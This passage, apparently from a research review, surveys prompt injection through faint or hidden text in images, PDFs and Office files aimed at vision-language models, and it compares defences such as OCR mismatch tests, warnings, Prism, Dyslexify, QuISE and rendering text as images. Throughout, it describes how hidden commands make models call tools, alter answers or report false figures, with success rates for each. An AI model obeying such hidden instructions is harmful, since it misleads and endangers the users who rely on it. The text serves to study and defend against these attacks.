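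PhantomLint raised three false alarms on 3,257 papers accepted at a machine learning conference, a rate of 0.092%. It found the hidden prompt in all 113 real documents that had one. Both figures probably make the mismatch test look more accurate than it is. The tool compares only text that already looks like a prompt, so OCR errors elsewhere on the page can't cause false alarms. Murray found many of the 113 documents by searching for well-known phrases, some of which were on the tool's list.

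The OCR program, Tesseract, could read text at level 254 on white, so Murray had to make it less sensitive by having PhantomLint blur low-contrast areas before reading them. The blurring is a crude approximation of human vision, and the paper reports no test of it with people.

A program that tests for hidden text in pixels would have to tolerate reading errors. If each reading got 1% of words wrong, two readings of a 500-word page would differ on about ten words even with nothing hidden. The program could ignore differences shorter than four words in a row, which would remove nearly all of these false alarms if the errors were independent. But misreadings tend to cluster in small or damaged print, and the rule would miss hidden text consisting of a single date. The program must also read faint text at least as well as the model it protects, so the safest reader may be the model itself.

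On a web page, a program can get some of this information without OCR. The page's code declares each piece of text's colour, opacity and font size, so the program can calculate contrast and size and compare them with human thresholds. However, declared colours can be misleading, as with a white heading over a dark photograph. The program could test doubtful cases by hiding the element and checking whether the screenshot changes, as Xu and Wang did in their audit of app screens.

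Checking declared colours also misses text inside an image, which is where Brave's researchers hid theirs. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) describes the same gap in digital investigations. It lists low-contrast text in images as visible to a model but hidden from human examiners and from forensic tools that don't run OCR.

In *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, Li (2026) found many cases where the text a model receives from an Office file differs from what Word, Excel or PowerPoint displays. Li developed a defence called Prism, which passes only the visible text to the model. Prism can identify most of this text from the file's formatting rules, in about half a millisecond per document. When the rules leave a case open, it renders the document with several programs and compares the results, which is slower. Li reports that Prism mitigates attacks that exploit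 these differences and also works against attack content it had not seen before.

Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, tested 25 ways in which the text extracted from a PDF can differ from the page. Each of the seven commercial services they tested was vulnerable to at least 12. In some cases all the text was visible, but the software extracted it in a different order or as different characters. Filters that look only for hidden text miss these cases. Liu and Ming suggest comparing the extracted text with the displayed page as a longer-term defence.

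### Warnings and text recognition

Warnings also target instructions. An application can tell the model that text in images is data, or extract the text with OCR and label it as untrusted. *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) tested several such defences against images designed to make a model call a software tool chosen by the attacker. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
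|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Prompt: treat text in images as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Prompt: use tools only if the user asks | 46% | 8% | 18% |
| Strong JPEG compression | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Halve the resolution, then restore the size | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| OCR text with suspected attacks removed | 38% | 19% | 46% |
| The same, plus a warning | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| Full OCR text between two warnings | 21% | 6% | 5% |

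In the OCR defences, the model received the extracted text along with the original image. No defence brought the rate close to zero for all three models. Putting the full OCR text between two warnings worked best on average, even though it removed nothing. Adding a warning to the filtered text also helped every model, so the warnings may matter more than the filtering. That warning was to ignore any instruction that appeared in the image but not in the OCR text, so the model itself had to check for mismatches between the two.

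The defences probably protect less than these rates suggest. Chen and colleagues optimised the images against models without defences, whereas a determined attacker would adapt them to each defence. They also do not report how the models perform on harmless tasks with the defences in place, although halving the resolution, for example, could make small print unreadable.

The defence table also doesn't measure protection against faint text, because its images used the highest contrast in the study. In a separate test without defences, Chen and colleagues lowered the contrast in steps. At the lowest setting, the success rate fell to 0% for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 but was still 77% for Gemini. Chen and colleagues didn't ask the models to transcribe the text, so it is unclear whether GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 couldn't read it or read it and gave it less weight.

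### Reducing the influence of all text

Some defences reduce the influence of any text in an image, including text that gives no instructions. CLIP, for example, can mistake an object for something else when someone sticks a label with the wrong word on it. To reduce such errors, *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) targets attention heads, the parts of CLIP's vision encoder that pass information between image patches. It identifies the heads that concentrate on areas with text and stops them from contributing to the encoder's summary of the image.

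They switched the heads off one at a time, starting with those most focused on text. They left a head off only if this improved accuracy on images with misleading words, and stopped before accuracy on ordinary images fell by one percentage point. They left off 8 of 144 heads in the smallest model and at most about 10% in any model.

Across five sizes of CLIP, accuracy on photographs with misleading words rose by 17 to 22 points, while accuracy on the same kinds of photographs without added words fell by less than one point. Reading ability fell sharply, with the smallest model's accuracy on a word-recognition test dropping from 55.5% to 25.0%. That loss may be acceptable in a program that only classifies skin lesions, a task the researchers also tested, but it would make a model useless for reading receipts.

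Finding text with OCR and blurring it worked even better than Dyslexify on the photographs with misleading words, and hardly changed accuracy on ordinary ones. Unlike Dyslexify, it needs an OCR step for every image. Hufe and colleagues warn that Dyslexify may not protect VLMs, because many use features from individual patches as well as the image summary. The text could still reach the language model through the patch features.

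*QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) keeps more of a model's reading ability. It has the model itself pick out text that might affect its answer, then replaces this text with irrelevant words in one copy of the image and different irrelevant words in another. If the model gives the same valid answer to both copies, the system uses that answer. Otherwise, it keeps the answer to the original image.

QuISE corrected 68% to 75% of the errors caused by misleading words in four models, and made about 1% or less of the correct answers wrong. It didn't reduce performance on recognition tasks that didn't require reading. On questions about text in harmless images, Qwen2.5-VL kept about 80% of its original score with QuISE. When QuISE used only one edited copy and didn't check for agreement, the model kept 40%.

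Changing or removing the misleading words improved accuracy much more than changing their appearance. Two models averaged 57.1% accuracy on attacked images. Blur, lower contrast and three other changes to the text's appearance raised this to 64.6% on average, while replacing, scrambling or removing the text raised it to 86.6%. The lower-contrast text still had about 65% of its original contrast, so these results don't show how the models handle text near the limit of human vision.

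Lu and colleagues tested QuISE on questions that a model could answer from the rest of the picture. QuISE would probably help less with documents, where the right answer is text. If a form gives one due date in print and another in faint letters, QuISE may replace both dates. The model would then get no useful answer from either edited copy, and the system would go back to the original image. Software could instead replace only the text that fails a mismatch test, though no one seems to have tried this.

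*AVERT* (2026) also checks the model's answers, flagging and then repairing suspicious ones, but the published examples use small pixel changes rather than faint text.

### Instructions in images and instructions in text

Models already tend to favor typed instructions over instructions in images. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) gave six VLMs two conflicting instructions, one typed and one in an image. The models were between 2 and 300 times as likely to follow the typed one. When they received only one instruction, they nearly always followed it in either form, so they were clearly able to read the images.

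The researchers turned this into a defence by converting untrusted text, such as emails and web pages, into images before the model received it. In one set of tests with fixed attacks, the success rate fell from 75.0% to 0% for GPT-5.4 mini and from 98.2% to 55.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They then combined automated attacks with attacks that seven experts found in 144 hours of work. On banking tasks, the share of cases in which at least one attack succeeded fell from 97.6% to 9.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only from 100% to 97.8% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

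The defence had little effect on customer-service tasks, where success fell by at most 2.1 points. On programming tasks, two of the three models lost 9 or 10 points, because a single misread character can break an edit to a program.

Text in a screenshot or scan is already in an image, so this defence can't add protection there. But the results suggest that hidden text in images is less dangerous than the same text would be if a program extracted it and passed it on as ordinary text.

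This advantage depends on how developers train their models. Zhang and colleagues trained three open models to follow harmless instructions in images, and the success rate of attacks in images rose by 13 to 19 points. Training agents to work from screenshots could have the same effect if it teaches them to follow any instruction on the screen.

How often models obey also depends on the kind of instruction. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, placed commands in documents and asked six models ordinary questions about the documents. The commands asked the model to add a line to its answer, change the answer's format, or replace the answer with a fixed phrase. Each cell gives the share of commands the model carried out when the document was text, then the share when it was an image.

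| Model | Add a line | Change the format | Replace the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.8%, 5.0% | 71.7%, 11.4% | 98.7%, 78.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.0%, 0% | 72.1%, 0% | 29.5%, 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.5%, 0% | 5.1%, 0% | 0.9%, 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94.0%, 47.3% | 97.9%, 59.8% | 30.6%, 0.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 65.1%, 4.5% | 61.6%, 1.9% | 0.2%, 0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 64.9%, 0.6% | 89.3%, 6.7% | 3.6%, 0% |

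Qwen mostly ignored image commands to add a line, but usually obeyed image commands to replace its answer. A test with only one kind of command could therefore make a model look much safer than it is. Trying up to eight wordings closed most of the gap between text commands and image commands for Qwen, and for Gemini on the first two kinds of command. GPT-5-nano remained much more resistant to image commands.

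Models often read commands without following them. On a subset of the documents, Gemini could transcribe over 90% of the commands in images that asked it to add a line or change the format, but it followed only 38% of the former and 58% of the latter. Qwen followed 1.1% of these two kinds of command when it received page images, but 41.8% when it received an OCR transcript instead. An OCR defence can therefore make a model more likely to follow such commands if it passes on the transcript without a warning.

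Liu and colleagues also found that deleting a command after the encoder has processed the image may not work. When they stopped Qwen from using the visual tokens at the command's position, it still added the requested line in 47% of cases, compared with 53% without the block, because the encoder had already spread the command to other tokens on the page. With typed text, the same kind of block reduced the rate from 91% to zero. If this also holds for faint text, a defence that removes the text must do so in the pixels, before the encoder runs.

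### Ignoring hidden text or reporting it

A model could either never read hidden text, or read it and tell the user about it as untrusted content. In the earlier form, for example, the printed due date is 2 May, and a faint line changes it to 9 May and contains an instruction to reply in French.

If a filter removes the faint line, the model answers 2 May in the user's language. The line's wording doesn't matter, and the model doesn't have to recognise an attack. The user can also check the answer against the page, because it is based only on text they can see. Ignoring hidden text works equally well against commands and false facts, which is the strongest argument for it.

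But the line might be a genuine correction that someone wrote in pencil. The user would then get the wrong date and no hint that another one existed. If the line was an attack, nobody would find out. Filtering also doesn't catch text that people could see but don't notice.

A model that reads the hidden line but treats it as untrusted can still read pencil notes and faded print, and it can warn the user about an attack. If the model has learned not to follow instructions in documents, it is also protected against visible commands. However, this protection depends on the model's behaviour, and the results for different wordings show that this can vary considerably.

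False facts are harder to guard against with this training than hidden instructions. A model can ignore a hidden instruction to reply in French and still give the false date of 9 May, because a date isn't an instruction. In one of Li's examples, a spreadsheet stores a total of $1,000,000 but displays it as $1,000. A model that reports the stored figure isn't following an instruction, so training against prompt injection would not help. All eight chat assistants and coding agents tested with files of this kind gave misleading answers to at least one type of file.

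The model would have to give the source of each date, reporting 2 May as the printed date and 9 May as the date in a line that the user may not be able to see. It can do this only if it can identify the line as faint. Models are unreliable at this. For example, Qwen3-VL-4B described a pale placeholder as ordinary black text. A mismatch test could supply this information by marking the text that a reference viewer could not see.

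Reporting all faint text would soon annoy users. Xu and Wang's first audit found about one faint element for every three app screens, all presumably harmless. A system could report faint text only when it contains an instruction or contradicts something visible. This rule would still catch both parts of the line on the form.

Developers could train a model to handle faint text with three kinds of example: harmless text, instructions and false facts. The model would have to use or transcribe the harmless text when the user needs it, refuse the instructions, and point out what the false facts contradict. Without the harmless examples, it might learn to skip all faint text. No published study seems to have trained a VLM this way.

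Reporting hidden text is less useful when an agent works alone, because the user may read the report only after the agent has acted. The agent could instead choose its next action twice, once from the original screenshot and once from a filtered copy, and ask the user if the actions differ. This would catch a false fact as well as a command, even if the agent's explanation never mentioned the hidden text. It would roughly double the computation, and some pauses would be unnecessary because models don't always choose the same action when given the same screenshot twice.
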